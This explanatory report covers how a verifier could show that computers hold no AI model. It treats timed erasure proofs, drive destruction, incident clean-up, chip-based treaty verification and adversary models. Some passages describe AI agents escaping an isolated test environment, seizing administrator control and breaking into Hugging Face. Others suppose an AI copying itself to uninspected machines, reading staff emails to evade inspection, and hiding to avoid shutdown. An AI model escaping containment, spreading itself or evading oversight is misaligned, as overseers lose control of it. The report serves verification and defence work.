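H is a hash function determined by the seed, and p₁ to p_k are the nodes with arrows leading to n. If there are none, the label is H(n). The protocol then has four steps:

1. The verifier sends a new seed.
2. The prover calculates the labels and fills the memory with a selected set of them.
3. The verifier asks for the label at a random location and starts a clock.
4. The prover has to return the correct label before the deadline.

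The verifier repeats the last two steps many times. An honest prover only has to look up each label, but a cheater who has stored part of a model in a label's place has to rebuild that label.

How long this takes depends on the graph. Suppose that each label depends only on the one before it. A cheater could then keep every tenth label and rebuild any of the others with at most nine hashes, which would free 90% of the memory. Bursuc and colleagues therefore designed a *depth-robust* graph, in which long chains of calculation remain whichever labels the cheater keeps. If the memory should contain m labels and the cheater keeps only k, at least m − k of the locations require γ or more hashes, one after another. The cheater can't answer for those locations if

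q < γ

where q is the number of hashes the cheater can compute before the deadline.

The chance of passing r challenges is then at most about (k ÷ m)^r. Bursuc and colleagues give the example of a device with 100 KB of memory that may be hiding 6 KB of malware. A cheater can keep at most 94% of the labels, so 112 challenges reduce the chance of success to 0.94¹¹² ≈ 0.1%. They proved a somewhat weaker limit for a cheater who also guesses, and they leave closing this gap to later work.

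The prover needs many intermediate labels. If these took up a lot of memory, a cheater could hide a model in the memory set aside for them. The graph's design lets each step overwrite labels that are no longer needed. A prototype program for a small device took up only 3.4 KB.

The third protocol is faster because it splits the memory among many small graphs. In Bursuc and colleagues' example, rebuilding a missing label takes as few as 16 hashes. That may be enough to make a slow sensor miss a tight deadline, but a server's processor can compute tens of thousands of hashes in a millisecond.

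### Tests on very small devices

Gil-Pons and colleagues were the first to compare such protocols on the same hardware. They ran seven protocols on three cheap Texas Instruments chips, connected by Bluetooth to a laptop about a metre away. For the three timed protocols, they used 71 challenges, which gives a 99.9% assurance that at least 90% of the memory has been overwritten. The table gives the total time with the fastest hash function for each chip.

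| Protocol | Share of memory erased | Secure against a distant accomplice | F5529 chip, 2 KB | FR5994 chip, 2 KB | CC2652 chip, 8 KB |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random data, short reply (2010) | All | No | 2.9 s | 2.4 s | 23.2 s |
| Graph, slow for large memories (2011) | All | No | 10.0 s | 3.2 s | 1.9 s |
| Graph, faster for large memories (2014) | 1/32 | No | 16.7 s | 5.1 s | 1.3 s |
| Random data, more efficient (2015) | All | No | 2.9 s | 2.4 s | 23.3 s |
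| Random data, timed (2024) | 90% | Yes | 6.8 s | 6.8 s | 29.7 s |
| Graph, timed (2024) | 90% | Yes | 31.1 s | 13.3 s | 8.7 s |
| Many small graphs, timed (2024) | 90% | Yes | 18.3 s | 9.3 s | 7.2 s |

No protocol was best on all three chips. The CC2652 computes hashes quickly but took more than 20 seconds to receive 8 KB, because its version of Bluetooth adds a lot of overhead to every message, so the seed protocols did well on it. On the other two chips, receiving random data was faster than computing hashes.

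The 2011 protocol did surprisingly well, but 8 KB is very little memory. A 13.5 GB model is about 1.6 million times larger, and a method whose time grows with the square of the memory would take 2.7 trillion times as long to overwrite that much. The researchers erased only a fixed block of each chip's memory, because erasing a larger one might have overwritten data the program was using. The experiment therefore measured speed and didn't test whether anything could survive a full wipe.

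### Wiping an AI server

In 2026, the engineering company Amodo Design tried the graph method on larger machines. *Memory Wipes*, a post by samdorey on the company's blog, describes a first test on a Raspberry Pi 5, a computer about the size of a bank card. The program wiped more than 1,900 MB of the computer's 2 GB of working memory and all of an attached solid-state drive. The remaining 100 MB or so of memory could still hold about 200 million parameters at 4 bits each.

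An operating system doesn't normally let a program use all of the physical memory. It may move the program's data to disk, or stop the program when memory runs short. Amodo therefore built the wiping program into the core of Linux, where a mistake could crash the whole machine, and used a stripped-down version that lacked even the software for a screen.

The company then took measurements on a server with Nvidia H200 processors. Filling 130 GiB takes about 4.4 billion labels of 32 bytes each. But with a single large graph, the prover has to calculate 9.1 trillion labels, over 2,000 for each one it keeps. At the measured speed of 40.9 million hashes a second,

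time = 9.1 × 10¹² ÷ (40.9 × 10⁶) ≈ 222,000 seconds

or almost 62 hours. Smaller graphs need fewer extra labels, and several processor cores can work on them at once. They can't be too small, however, because γ shrinks with the graph. Amodo assumed a deadline of one millisecond, so

q = 40.9 × 10⁶ × 0.001 = 40,900 hashes

The graph's design requires γ to be a power of two, and the next one up is 65,536. Each graph then fills about 2 MB.

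Amodo used a different hash function for the graphics processors' own memory, one that suits those processors better. This makes it harder for a cheater to use the graphics processors to rebuild labels missing from the main memory, or the other way round.

From these measurements, samdorey estimates that wiping the working memory of a GB200 tray, a unit with several of Nvidia's newer AI processors, would take about 43 minutes. Nobody at Amodo has reported wiping a real GB200 this way. The post has needed one correction, because the original calculation left out part of the requirement to keep only labels that are hard to rebuild.

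The margin between q and γ is fairly small. A prover who secretly installed a processor 1.6 times as fast could rebuild missing labels in time. But the one-millisecond deadline is probably longer than necessary, since reading a label from working memory takes about 100 nanoseconds and a fast network adds only microseconds. A deadline of 0.1 milliseconds would reduce q to 4,090 and leave a wide margin.

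Disks are much slower to fill. Amodo's one-terabyte solid-state drive was advertised to write at 4,000 MB a second, but it slowed sharply after about 12 GiB. Filling it took about an hour and 35 minutes, at an average of 160 MiB a second. At that rate, a GB200 system with 15 TB of storage would take about 24 hours or more to fill, although writing to several drives at once might shorten this.

The graph may be unnecessary for disks this slow. A connection of about 1.4 Gbit/s can deliver random data as fast as Amodo's drive could write it, so the verifier could use the simpler protocol and send all the data. The verifier wouldn't have to store 15 TB, because it could generate the data from a seed kept secret from the prover. For a rack with 500 TB of memory and storage, sending the data over a 400 Gbit/s link would take nearly three hours.

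### How many questions to ask

The verifier doesn't have to check every location. If the prover can't answer for a fraction f of them, n random challenges catch the prover with probability

1 − (1 − f)^n

If a prover keeps a 13.5 GB model on a system with 15 TB of storage, the model takes up a fraction f = 13.5 ÷ 15,000 = 0.09% of the storage. About 3,300 challenges then give a 95% chance of catching it, and about 7,700 give a 99.9% chance. For a 95% chance of catching 1 GiB kept back on the same system, the verifier needs about 42,000 challenges. At a thousand challenges a second, these take less than a minute, so nearly all the time goes into filling the disks.

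Checking also requires little computation from the verifier, who calculates labels only for the graphs that contain a challenged location. With 2 MB graphs, 3,300 challenges require at most about 7 GB of labels, less than 1/2,000 of what the prover must store.

The formula assumes that the prover can't predict the locations and that an honest prover always answers in time. In practice, a busy cable or a slow disk will sometimes delay an answer. If one honest answer in 10,000 arrives late, about 28% of honest provers will miss at least one deadline in 3,300 challenges. Asking for the same label again is a bad idea, because a cheater will have had time to rebuild it. The verifier could instead send 10,000 challenges and tolerate a few late answers. An honest prover would be late about once on average, and a prover hiding 13.5 GB about ten times.

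### What the proof takes for granted

The verifier has to know the device's true capacity, because any storage hidden by altered firmware stays free for a model. But a drive controller can't pass this test by returning zeros or old data, as it could in a search. The verifier knows what data the drive should return, so the controller has to store that data somewhere.

That makes the physical inspection easier. The inspector has to find all the storage chips and establish how much each can hold, rather than show that the firmware can be trusted. This isn't trivial in a data centre, where network switches and other equipment have memory too. Amodo expects that less than 1 GiB of a system's memory would be impossible to wipe, but has not yet shown this on an AI server. Thirteen machines with 1 GiB unwiped on each could together hold a 13.5 GB model.

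Outside help is harder to exclude in a data centre than one might think. A signal travels at most about 300,000 km a second, so with a deadline of one millisecond an accomplice could be as far away as

300,000 km/s × 0.001 s ÷ 2 = 150 km

A deadline of one microsecond would reduce this distance to 150 metres, but a solid-state drive usually takes much longer than that to read a block. Timing alone therefore can't show that an answer came from the disk under test instead of one in the next rack. The verifier would have to unplug the network cables and check for radio links before relying on the result.

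All the storage that the prover can reach has to be full at the same moment. If the verifier wipes one disk and then another, the prover can move the model to the second disk during the first wipe and back during the second. On a single computer, the verifier can prevent this by filling all the disks and memory chips, then challenging locations across them in random order. With many computers, the verifier could also wipe them one at a time, as long as each stays disconnected and under guard until the last one is finished. Neither method detects a copy of the model on a removable drive that someone has hidden.

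The prover will also want some data back. A hospital can't lose its patient records, and any backup made before the wipe could contain the model. Programs are fairly easy to reinstall, because the verifier can get them from the publisher and compare hashes. For other data, the verifier has to search the backup, which raises the same difficulties as searching a disk. But the backup may be much smaller than the original disk, and the verifier can refuse to restore anything unreadable. A workstation whose files are all on a central server loses almost nothing in a wipe, so it's a much better candidate for wiping than the server.

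The test shows only that the memory was full when the verifier checked it. Somebody could copy a model back from a USB stick a minute later.

### Destroying the hardware

A verifier who watches somebody shred or melt a drive doesn't have to know its capacity or measure any response times. Destruction also works on drives that have altered firmware or no longer start, and it removes the doubt about whether old data could be recovered after overwriting. Gil-Pons and colleagues point out that erasure protocols aim to stop malware from running, not to defeat a laboratory that tries to recover old data. Such recovery is a practical concern with solid-state drives, whose spare cells may still hold old data.

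The shredder has to cut the drive finely, because a storage chip the size of a fingernail can hold several models. The verifier also has to make sure that the drive being shredded came from the computer and that the computer had no second drive.

Destroying a whole AI server would be very expensive, but it is usually enough to destroy the drives, because working memory loses its contents when the power is off. The main board also has a small firmware chip, often with around 32 MB of storage, which could hold about 64 million parameters at 4 bits. For a company with good backups, new drives may well cost less than a day without its servers. An owner who has no clean copy of the data loses it permanently, as with overwriting.

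### What responders do after a break-in

People who clean up after hackers often replace a suspect system instead of searching it. They delete it and install a new one from an *image*, a stored copy of a system they believe is clean. A recent case involved AI agents that in July 2026 escaped from an isolated test environment at OpenAI and broke into computers at the model-sharing company Hugging Face.

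Hugging Face rebuilt about a third of its infrastructure from clean images, according to Red Sky Alliance's *Rebuilding Hugging Face*. The agents had left code from hacking exercises all over the systems, and staff struggled to tell it from real rootkits. When in doubt, they rebuilt the system. The account comes from the Cloud Security Alliance's *Hugging Face Incident Initial Post-Mortem* (2026), to which Hugging Face contributed.

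This was a sensible policy, because rebuilding a clean machine takes some time, whereas leaving a rootkit in place could let the attacker return. But it depends on having clean images. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports that the company checked its container images and published packages and found them clean. So Hugging Face still had to do some searching, though presumably much less than a full examination of every affected machine would have required.

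Rebuilding a system protects less well against a dormant model than a proof of erasure does. The new system might fill only 20 GB of a one-terabyte disk, and unless somebody overwrites the other 980 GB, the old data may still be there. This is usually acceptable for ordinary malware, since nothing on the new system will start the old program. But anyone who later recovers a model's weights from the unused space can still use them.

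OpenAI's August 2026 technical report describes an earlier clean-up at the company. On 5 July, responders found that someone had gained administrator control of an internal service that supplied software packages to the test environment. OpenAI later traced this to its own agents. The responders took the service offline, preserved its storage and revoked the agents' credentials. Cyber tests resumed on 7 July. The next day, agents began using another flaw in the same software to reach the internet, and the break-in at Hugging Face followed. The clean-up had removed the agents' access and the tools they had installed, but the new installation of the software still had a flaw nobody knew about.

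Preserving the storage was good practice, because investigators needed it to work out what happened. But if a model had copied itself to the machine, the preserved disk would have contained that copy. Responders who want both the evidence and a clean network would have to keep such a disk disconnected and locked away, and record it as a place where the model may still exist.

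## Checking chips, computing power or functions instead of files

No government could search or overwrite every disk in another country. Most proposals for verifying agreements about AI therefore rely on counting the specialised chips that train and run large models, and checking what those chips are doing. A few instead involve checking that AI can't control a particular function, such as firing a weapon.

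### Why chips are easier to count than models

*Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a RAND working paper (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), compares the resources a verifier could track. Electricity has too many other uses to be a useful measure, and stored data and algorithms take up far less physical space than chips. The paper covers only "large-scale" AI, which means thousands of AI chips working for several months. Five thousand of Nvidia's H100 chips would have cost roughly $156 million in 2025 and would draw 3.5 megawatts, not counting cooling, while the model they produce could be stored on a device that fits in a pocket.

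Nobody can copy a chip the way they copy a file, so a list of a country's chips changes only when somebody makes, moves or destroys one, while a list of its models could be wrong within minutes. Very few companies can make the most advanced chips. According to *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), the Taiwanese company TSMC has about 90% of the market for the most advanced logic chips, and the Dutch company ASML is the only maker of a machine essential for producing them.

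*What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?*, a 2023 paper by Yonadav Shavit, introduced the idea of checking AI training through chips. In his scheme, each chip occasionally saves a snapshot of the weights in its memory, and the developer keeps enough records of every training run to show how those weights were produced. The verifier compares snapshots from a sample of chips with the records, and tracks new chips from the factory so that nobody can secretly build up a large stock. A model that is stored but not running isn't in any chip's memory, so the snapshots would miss it.

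### What a verifier of computing has to establish

Baker and colleagues divide the verifier's task into four parts. The prover first declares its large groups of chips and what it uses them for.

| Subgoal | What the verifier checks | How a prover might cheat |
|---|---|---|
| 1.A | The declared computing took place as declared | Declare a harmless training run and carry out another |
| 1.B | The declared models, data and code obey the rules | Declare a model honestly and hope nobody notices that it lacks an approval |
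| 2.A | The declared chips did no other large-scale work | Run a secret job in a known data centre |
| 2.B | The prover has no other large collection of AI chips | Build a hidden data centre, or spread the chips over many sites |

If all four claims are true, the prover can't have broken the rules on a large scale. But a prover who wants to cheat will choose the violation least likely to be caught. If the verifier would catch 95% of violations of the first three kinds but only 40% of hidden data centres, the prover will build a hidden data centre, and the whole system is only about 40% effective. Several small violations could also add up to a large one, so Baker and colleagues suggest setting the limit for each part below the overall limit.

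Subgoal 2.B is a claim of absence, like the claim that a computer holds no model. It is easier to check because the verifier is looking for buildings full of hot machinery, but many technical proposals still leave it to others. Cankaya and colleagues, who propose fingerprinting all the data entering and leaving a cluster, work on 1.A and 2.A and put 2.B outside their scope. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), which classifies ways to track and inspect AI chips, leaves out ordinary processors and consumer graphics cards, and leaves open whether such hardware could be enough to violate an agreement.

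Baker and colleagues exclude small-scale computing because checking it would mean intruding on small companies and even people's own computers. They see this exclusion partly as an advantage, since it limits what governments can monitor. They also admit that a frontier model (one of the most capable at the time) may be dangerous even when run on a small scale.

Two of the six approaches, security features inside the chips and devices on the cables between them, might still help with small-scale use. Either could keep a model's weights encrypted so that only approved chips can decrypt them. Power sensors are unlikely to help, because a small deployment could fit within their margin of error. Whistleblowers may not help much either, because very few people need to know about a small deployment.

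*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) recommends tracking chips more than data centres. Developers are getting better at training one model across several sites, so a group of modest data centres could replace one huge one. Inspectors would count the chips at each site and install cameras to make sure none leave. The verifier would ideally ignore sites too small to matter, but Scher and Thiergart warn that several sites with perhaps 5,000 chips each could together carry out a large training run.

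They also discuss checking how people use finished models, which requires the verifier to know about every running copy. One approach they consider promising is to secure a data centre so well that the weights can't leave, and then monitor it closely. This comes closer to tracking the model itself than counting chips does. But like any guarded boundary, it can't contain models whose developers have already published the weights.

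### A draft treaty with numbers

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) drafted an agreement to stop anyone from building an AI that surpasses humans at all cognitive tasks. The agreement is useful because it sets specific numerical limits, which they call their best guesses. They measure training in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single additions or multiplications, and computing capacity in "H100-equivalents".

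- Training with less than 10²² FLOP needs no approval.
- Between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP, American and Chinese inspectors must both approve the training in advance.
- The agreement bans training above 10²⁴ FLOP, which is about a third of what the Chinese company DeepSeek used for its V3 model.
- It also bans further training of an existing model with more than 10²³ FLOP.
- Any group of chips with a capacity above 16 H100-equivalents must be in a declared and monitored facility.

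The limits on training and on chips are connected. An H100 can do about 1.98 × 10¹⁵ operations a second on 8-bit numbers, and the drafters assume that training keeps it half busy. A group of 16 would then take

10²² ÷ (16 × 0.99 × 10¹⁵) ≈ 631,000 seconds

or 7.3 days, to reach the lowest threshold, and two years to reach 10²⁴ FLOP. The drafters consider two years somewhat impractical for a cheat. The limit on further training is less secure. By the same calculation, 16 unmonitored chips could reach 10²³ FLOP in 73 days, so somebody could substantially alter an existing model in a little over ten weeks without owning enough chips to have to declare them.

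The agreement doesn't try to remove existing models. In mid-2025 there were between 50 and 100 models trained with more than 10²⁴ FLOP, and developers had published the weights of many of them. Scher and colleagues conclude that it is "not feasible to prevent people from using them", and the agreement lets people keep running them. A country could therefore keep many copies of these models and still comply.

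Sixteen H100s are also enough to run a model. Together they have 1,280 GB of memory (80 GB each), and the largest version of Llama 3.1 takes up about 812 GB at 16 bits. The limit of 16 chips therefore makes sense only as a limit on training. The drafters say that if somebody had already trained a model that could cause a catastrophe merely by running, governments would also need to control the use of models, which would require more invasive measures.

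### How small a cluster inspectors could find

Scher and colleagues estimate how quickly a cluster of each size could reach the training thresholds and how soon authorities could register every cluster of that size. They also rate the methods other countries could use to check.

| H100-equivalents | Time to 10²² FLOP | Time to 10²⁴ FLOP | All registered by | Satellite images | Inspections |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
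| 100,000 | 2 minutes | 3 hours | Day 1 | Very useful | Very useful |
| 10,000 | 17 minutes | 1.2 days | Day 1 | Very useful | Very useful |
| 1,000 | 3 hours | 12 days | Day 10 | Somewhat useful | Very useful |
| 100 | 1.2 days | 117 days | Day 100 | Not useful | Very useful |
| 16 | 7.3 days | 2 years | Year 2 | Not useful | Somewhat useful |
| 1 | 117 days | 32 years | Never | Not useful | Not useful |

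For the smallest clusters, the verifier would have to rely mainly on sales records, compulsory declarations, whistleblowers and black-market monitoring. Sixteen H100s draw about 11 kilowatts, roughly as much as a home charger for an electric car, so they don't need a special building or power line. Smuggling makes sales records less reliable. The drafters think smugglers had probably already brought between 100,000 and a million H100s into China, enough for at least 6,000 clusters of 16.

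The schedule in the table also conflicts with the treaty text, which gives each country 120 days to locate all its clusters above the limit and move them to declared facilities. The drafters estimate that finding the smallest of these clusters would take until the second year.

If a country suspects a hidden site, it can ask for a *challenge inspection*. The inspected country must give access within 24 hours of the decision and faces at most 20 such inspections a year. In the meantime, other countries may watch the site and search the people and vehicles that leave. This could work well against a hidden data centre, because removing a thousand chips in a day means getting truckloads of servers past the observers. It would work badly against stored weights. Amodo's slow drive took about an hour and a half to fill with new data, so the owner of a similar drive could overwrite a model many times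 before the inspectors got in.

Another weak point is that an inspection requires consensus on the agreement's Executive Council. The council at first consists only of the United States and China, so either could veto an inspection of its own territory. However, Baker and colleagues point out that a verifier can treat a refusal to cooperate as a sign of a violation, as happens in nuclear non-proliferation.

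### Checking what AI can control

A treaty could also leave both chips and models where they are and restrict what AI may do. *AI Verification* (Mittelsteadt, 2021), a report for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), considers how to verify that AI doesn't control certain functions of a military machine. Its main example is a drone that must not use force without a human decision.

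Mittelsteadt divides the drone into two kinds of area. *Quarantine zones* hold secret software, such as the operating system. Inspectors don't look inside these zones and assume that they contain AI. *Verification zones* contain the parts that AI must not control, and inspectors can examine their code and hardware. Without this division, inspectors would have to search all the drone's software, since a hidden AI program could be anywhere in it. No military is likely to allow that, and the inspectors might not understand what they read.

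To check the drone, an inspector

1. opens the part that releases weapons, which is a verification zone,
2. confirms that it contains no AI, and
3. traces every instruction that can enter it back to its source.

The drone fails inspection if an instruction could come from a quarantine zone, because an AI there might have sent it. It passes if every instruction comes from a human operator through parts that the inspector can also examine. The simplest way to separate the zones is to leave out any physical connection between them. The other way is to use a *checkpoint*, a small program that blocks all instructions except those from approved sources, so that the inspector has one short piece of code to read.

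The claim is easier to verify because it concerns a limited number of connections instead of everything stored on the machine. If the weapons part has three incoming wires, the inspector has to trace only those three, regardless of how many models are in the navigation computer. Encrypted storage in a quarantine zone doesn't matter either, since the inspector already assumes it contains a model.

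The same reasoning could help a hospital after a break-in. If its drug pumps have no network connection or radio and take instructions only from buttons on the front, the staff can keep using them while they search the other computers. They still have to check that nobody tampered with the pumps before they were disconnected.

Mittelsteadt acknowledges that current machines are often too interconnected to divide this way and that checkpoints could slow them down. Opening part of a weapon to inspectors also creates a security risk. Software can change immediately after an inspection, so he suggests that inspectors keep a hash of the approved code and check the machine's code against it later. This check depends on the machine reporting its code accurately, which is hard to ensure when the prover owns the machine.

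A more basic limitation is that inspectors can trace an instruction to a person but can't tell why the person gave it. An operator who approves every target suggested by an AI on another computer would pass the inspection. Mittelsteadt allows for a checkpoint that accepts target coordinates from an AI but blocks its commands to fire. Whether a human is then deciding what to attack depends on how carefully they review each target.

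### Looking for AI chips

Mittelsteadt also proposes a simpler inspection: opening the machine and looking for AI chips. If the weapons part has no AI chips and is not connected to a part that has them, AI probably does not control it. This inspection reveals fewer secrets than reading code. He calls the method blunt and recommends it mainly as a first check, because ordinary processors can also run AI, usually more slowly.

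He justifies relying on chips by arguing that military machines have to react quickly. A large drone or an autonomous vehicle must process what its sensors detect in a fraction of a second, and an AI too slow to do so may not be much of a threat. This argument is reasonable for vehicles, though he accepts that an ordinary processor may be enough for a small drone. It is much less convincing for a language model that writes computer code or plans an attack, which can still be useful if it takes all night.

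A rough calculation shows how slow an ordinary computer would be. To produce one token, most small models have to read all their weights from memory once, so

tokens per second ≤ memory speed ÷ size of the weights

A typical new desktop computer can read about 80 GB a second from its working memory. A model that reads all 13.5 GB of its weights for each token can therefore produce at most about six tokens a second, which is roughly as fast as a person reads. A 2 GB model could reach 40. Some models use only part of their weights for each token, so they can run faster than their size suggests. Even at one token a second, a model would produce 86,400 tokens a day, about the length of a short novel.

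The chip test has also become more prone to false positives. Mittelsteadt cited a forecast that specialised chips would largely replace ordinary processors in AI systems within five years, and hoped this would make those systems easy to identify. Specialised AI circuits did become common, but manufacturers now build them into the main processors of ordinary phones and laptops. An inspector who treated them as evidence of a banned AI system would have to flag most new phones.

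Checking for AI chips can't show whether a model is stored on a computer, because a model that isn't running doesn't need them and a workstation full of AI chips may hold no model.

### How long a hardware limit lasts

Any limit on hardware assumes that dangerous models need a lot of it, and they need less every year. Scher and colleagues use an estimate from Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models*, that the computing needed to train a model to a fixed level of ability falls by a factor of three each year. With 16 H100s,

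training time = 730 days ÷ 3^(years from now)

for a model as good as one that takes 10²⁴ FLOP today. That comes to about eight months after one year, 81 days after two and 27 days after three.

To keep the same protection, the verifier would have to lower the limit from 16 chips to about five after one year, two after two years and 0.6 after three. The drafters' table lists no useful method for finding even one chip. They expect verification to last only a few years without much harsher monitoring, because ordinary consumer computers would eventually become dangerous.

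Progress could also come in sudden jumps that the average doesn't show. Ho and colleagues estimate that the invention of the transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, cut the computing needed by a factor of 7.2, equivalent to about two years of normal progress.

This is why the draft treaty also restricts research into more efficient training, which its drafters regard as regrettable but necessary. The restriction creates another difficulty for verification, because a few researchers with ordinary computers are much harder to detect than a data centre.

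These figures are about training. For somebody who already has the weights, the size of a capable model matters more, and it seems to be shrinking even faster. Xiao, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Densing Law of LLMs*, compared the number of parameters in published models with the number a reference series of models would need to get the same test scores. In the best models, the parameters needed for a given score halved about every 3.5 months. Over a year, that is a factor of

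2^(12 ÷ 3.5) ≈ 11

If the trend continued, in a year a model with about 2.5 billion parameters could match today's 27-billion-parameter model. At 4 bits per parameter, it would take up 1.2 GB, small enough for a phone.

That extrapolation is uncertain. Developers choose training data with the standard tests in mind, and test questions sometimes end up in that data, so a small model may match a large one on the tests and still do worse on unfamiliar tasks. There is presumably also a limit to how much ability fits into a gigabyte, though nobody knows what it is.

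Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, measured the hardware side more directly in *Frontier AI Performance Becomes Accessible on Consumer Hardware Within a Year* (2025). It found that a single high-end gaming card could run models about as good as the world's best from 6 to 12 months earlier. This comparison also relies on test scores. Such a card counts as less than one H100-equivalent, so even a limit set that low would not cover it.

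Developers can also use a large model to make a small one. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), citing Pistillo and Villalobos, describes how a developer could train a "teacher" model above a threshold, never release it, and distil it into a product below the threshold. MIRI's draft would ban training a new teacher of that size, but the models already published could serve as teachers.

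*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* cites Puri's finding that models well below current thresholds can already pose serious risks, but that lowering the threshold enough to stop attacks with them would disrupt many harmless academic and business uses. The paper concludes that regulators will have to keep adjusting training limits and eventually add tests of what models can do. Regulators can run those tests only on models they have found.

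Baker and colleagues also doubt that any fixed limit on computing can hold indefinitely. They see verification as a way to watch the most advanced models, so that governments can understand new abilities and prepare defences before those abilities spread. A few years may be long enough for that, but not for an agreement meant to stop anyone from having a particular ability. Weights that somebody has already stored don't need any more training, and the computers that can run them get cheaper over time.

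## What a certificate of absence would have to assume about the adversary

A file scan is enough to find a model its owner has forgotten, but it is useless against an owner who has rewritten the drive's firmware. A certificate that a computer holds no model therefore means little unless the verifier states what kind of adversary it assumed.

### Five adversaries

The table puts five adversaries roughly in order of how much the verifier has to stop trusting.

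| Adversary | Checks that still work | Assumption that carries the result |
|---|---|---|
| A careless owner | Scans for file headers, hashes and program traces | Nobody has altered or moved the model |
| An owner who hides files | Copying the drive on another computer, similarity tests on readable weights, refusing to clear unreadable data, overwriting | The drive returns everything stored on it |
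| An owner who controls the firmware | Overwriting with challenges, destroying the drives | The verifier knows each drive's true capacity |
| A state that controls the supply chain | Destroying the drives, overwriting after a physical count of the storage chips, power sensors that the verifier supplies | The verifier has found every device |
| An AI system that controls the machine | Reading the drive on a clean computer if its firmware is intact, overwriting, replacing the drives | The verifier's tools are clean and no other machine holds a copy |

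The error rates that researchers measure on ordinary files apply only to careless owners, because nobody made those files hard to find. An owner who is hiding a model probably knows how scanners work and can encrypt it. A better scanner won't help much with that. The verifier would do better to clear nothing it can't read or overwrite.

If the owner controls a drive's firmware, reading the drive can't prove that it holds no model, so the verifier has to fill the drive or destroy it. Few people can rewrite a drive's firmware, and the Equation Group seems to have done so to very few of its victims. A court checking a small company could reasonably ignore this possibility, as long as it discloses that in its finding.

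A state that controls the supply chain can order a factory to build drives with more capacity than their labels show, or chips with hardware trojans. It can also falsify the sales records that the verifier would use to list the country's devices. Inspectors can shred a doctored drive, but they can't shred drives in a building they don't know about. Against a state, finding all the computers is therefore likely to be harder than checking each one.

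The AI system's rank among the five adversaries depends on how many machines it can reach. On a single computer, it is a weaker opponent than a dishonest owner. Staff at a hospital that wants the AI gone, for example, will hand over every drive and say where the backups are, and the AI can't hide a drive in a drawer without human help. On a network, it may be the hardest of the five, since it can copy itself to a machine that nobody plans to inspect. It may also read the staff's emails about the inspection, so the verifier should avoid planning by email and bring tools that have never been on the hospital's network.

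### Five assumptions behind any certificate

Suppose a company declares 50 workstations, each with a one-terabyte drive. The verifier disconnects them all, overwrites their storage and challenges them, and every machine passes. To certify that the company holds no model, the verifier still has to make five assumptions.

1. The list of hardware is complete. If an engineer keeps a 51st drive in a desk drawer, all 50 test results are correct and the certificate is false. Purchase records and a search of the building help, but a memory card the size of a fingernail can hold a terabyte.
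2. The verifier knows how much each device can store. If a drive sold as one terabyte contains two terabytes of storage chips, it can return all of the verifier's data and still have room for 74 copies of a 13.5 GB model.
3. The prover can't influence the measuring device. In a timed erasure test, this is mainly a clock. On the server that Amodo Design measured, a cheater would need just over 1.6 milliseconds to rebuild a missing label, against an assumed deadline of one millisecond. A prover who could slow the verifier's clock enough to hide the difference would pass the test.
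4. Somebody keeps custody of the machines after the inspection. Otherwise somebody can copy a model back onto them, and the certificate describes only the past.
5. No copy exists elsewhere that somebody could reload. This is plainly false for a model with public weights. For a private model, the verifier would have to establish that no employee, customer or backup service kept a copy.

The fifth assumption is the hardest to check, because it is itself a claim of absence, and it covers every computer outside the building.

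Guarding the computers can partly make up for not knowing whether a copy of the model exists elsewhere, because a copy can't get back onto them while guards are watching. An incident responder can therefore restore a hospital's computers and keep them under guard. Guarding doesn't help a court that has ordered a company to delete a model, since a copy at an employee's home already breaks the order.

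A certificate can be doubtful even if each assumption is probably true. If the five are independent and each has a 95% chance of being true, the chance that all of them are is

0.95^5 ≈ 77%

An erasure test with enough challenges might miss a model only once in a thousand times. Nearly all the doubt would then come from the assumptions about the adversary, so making the test more accurate would hardly reduce it.

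### Adversaries who fear discovery

Many provers would cheat only if they expected to get away with it. Aumann and Lindell, in *Security Against Covert Adversaries*, call such a party a *covert adversary*. They study secure computation, in which parties who distrust each other calculate a joint result, such as the winner of an auction, without revealing their inputs.

Earlier research mostly assumed one of two kinds of adversary. A *semi-honest* party follows the instructions but tries to learn more than it should from the messages it receives. A *malicious* party may do anything. Protection against semi-honest parties is efficient but weak, and protection against malicious ones was too slow for most practical uses. Aumann and Lindell argue that many companies and governments fall between the two, because they would cheat but can't tolerate the embarrassment and bad press of being caught.

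The definition of security against covert adversaries uses a number ε, called the *deterrence factor*, which is above 0 and at most 1. The honest parties must detect any attempt to cheat with a probability of at least ε. Cheating can still succeed under this definition, and a cheater willing to risk being caught may learn the other side's secrets.

One of their protocols shows where ε comes from. One party sends the other a scrambled version of the agreed calculation. To deter it from scrambling a different calculation, the protocol makes it send two versions, and the other party picks one at random and checks how it was made. A sender who tampered with one version has a 1/2 chance of being caught. With ten versions, nine of which are checked, the chance rises to 9/10. In its most efficient form, the two-version protocol takes only twice as much work as one that protects only against semi-honest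 parties.

Aumann and Lindell considered a definition that required the honest parties to catch every cheating party with probability ε. But if a party cheats only 1% of the time, nobody can catch it more than 1% of the time, so they related the chance of detection to the chance that the party cheats. An inspectorate should likewise state its detection rate per violation, not per prover.

Even a low ε works against somebody who has to cheat repeatedly. If the checks are independent, the chance of escaping detection in k attempts is

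(1 − ε)^k

If each violation has a 10% chance of being detected (ε = 10%), a prover has a 35% chance of getting away with ten violations and a 0.5% chance of getting away with fifty. A data centre that secretly runs a banned model every day would therefore probably be caught eventually. Storing a dormant model is a single act that may never need repeating, so its owner's risk of detection doesn't build up in the same way.

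Cheating once pays on average if

(1 − ε) × gain > ε × penalty

assuming that a cheater who is found out gains nothing. With ε = 1/2, a penalty as large as the gain is enough to deter. With ε = 1%, the penalty has to be 99 times the gain. This may be realistic for a company that would gain a little from keeping an old model and lose its main customers if the public found out. It is less realistic for a state that expects a decisive military advantage.

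Deterrence also requires an adversary who knows about the violation and has something to lose. Penalties can't deter a careless owner who doesn't know that a browser has downloaded a model. An AI system still working inside a company might behave like a covert adversary, since discovery could lead the company to shut it down. Once the system has spread widely, losing a copy may do it little harm, so responders shouldn't count on deterrence.

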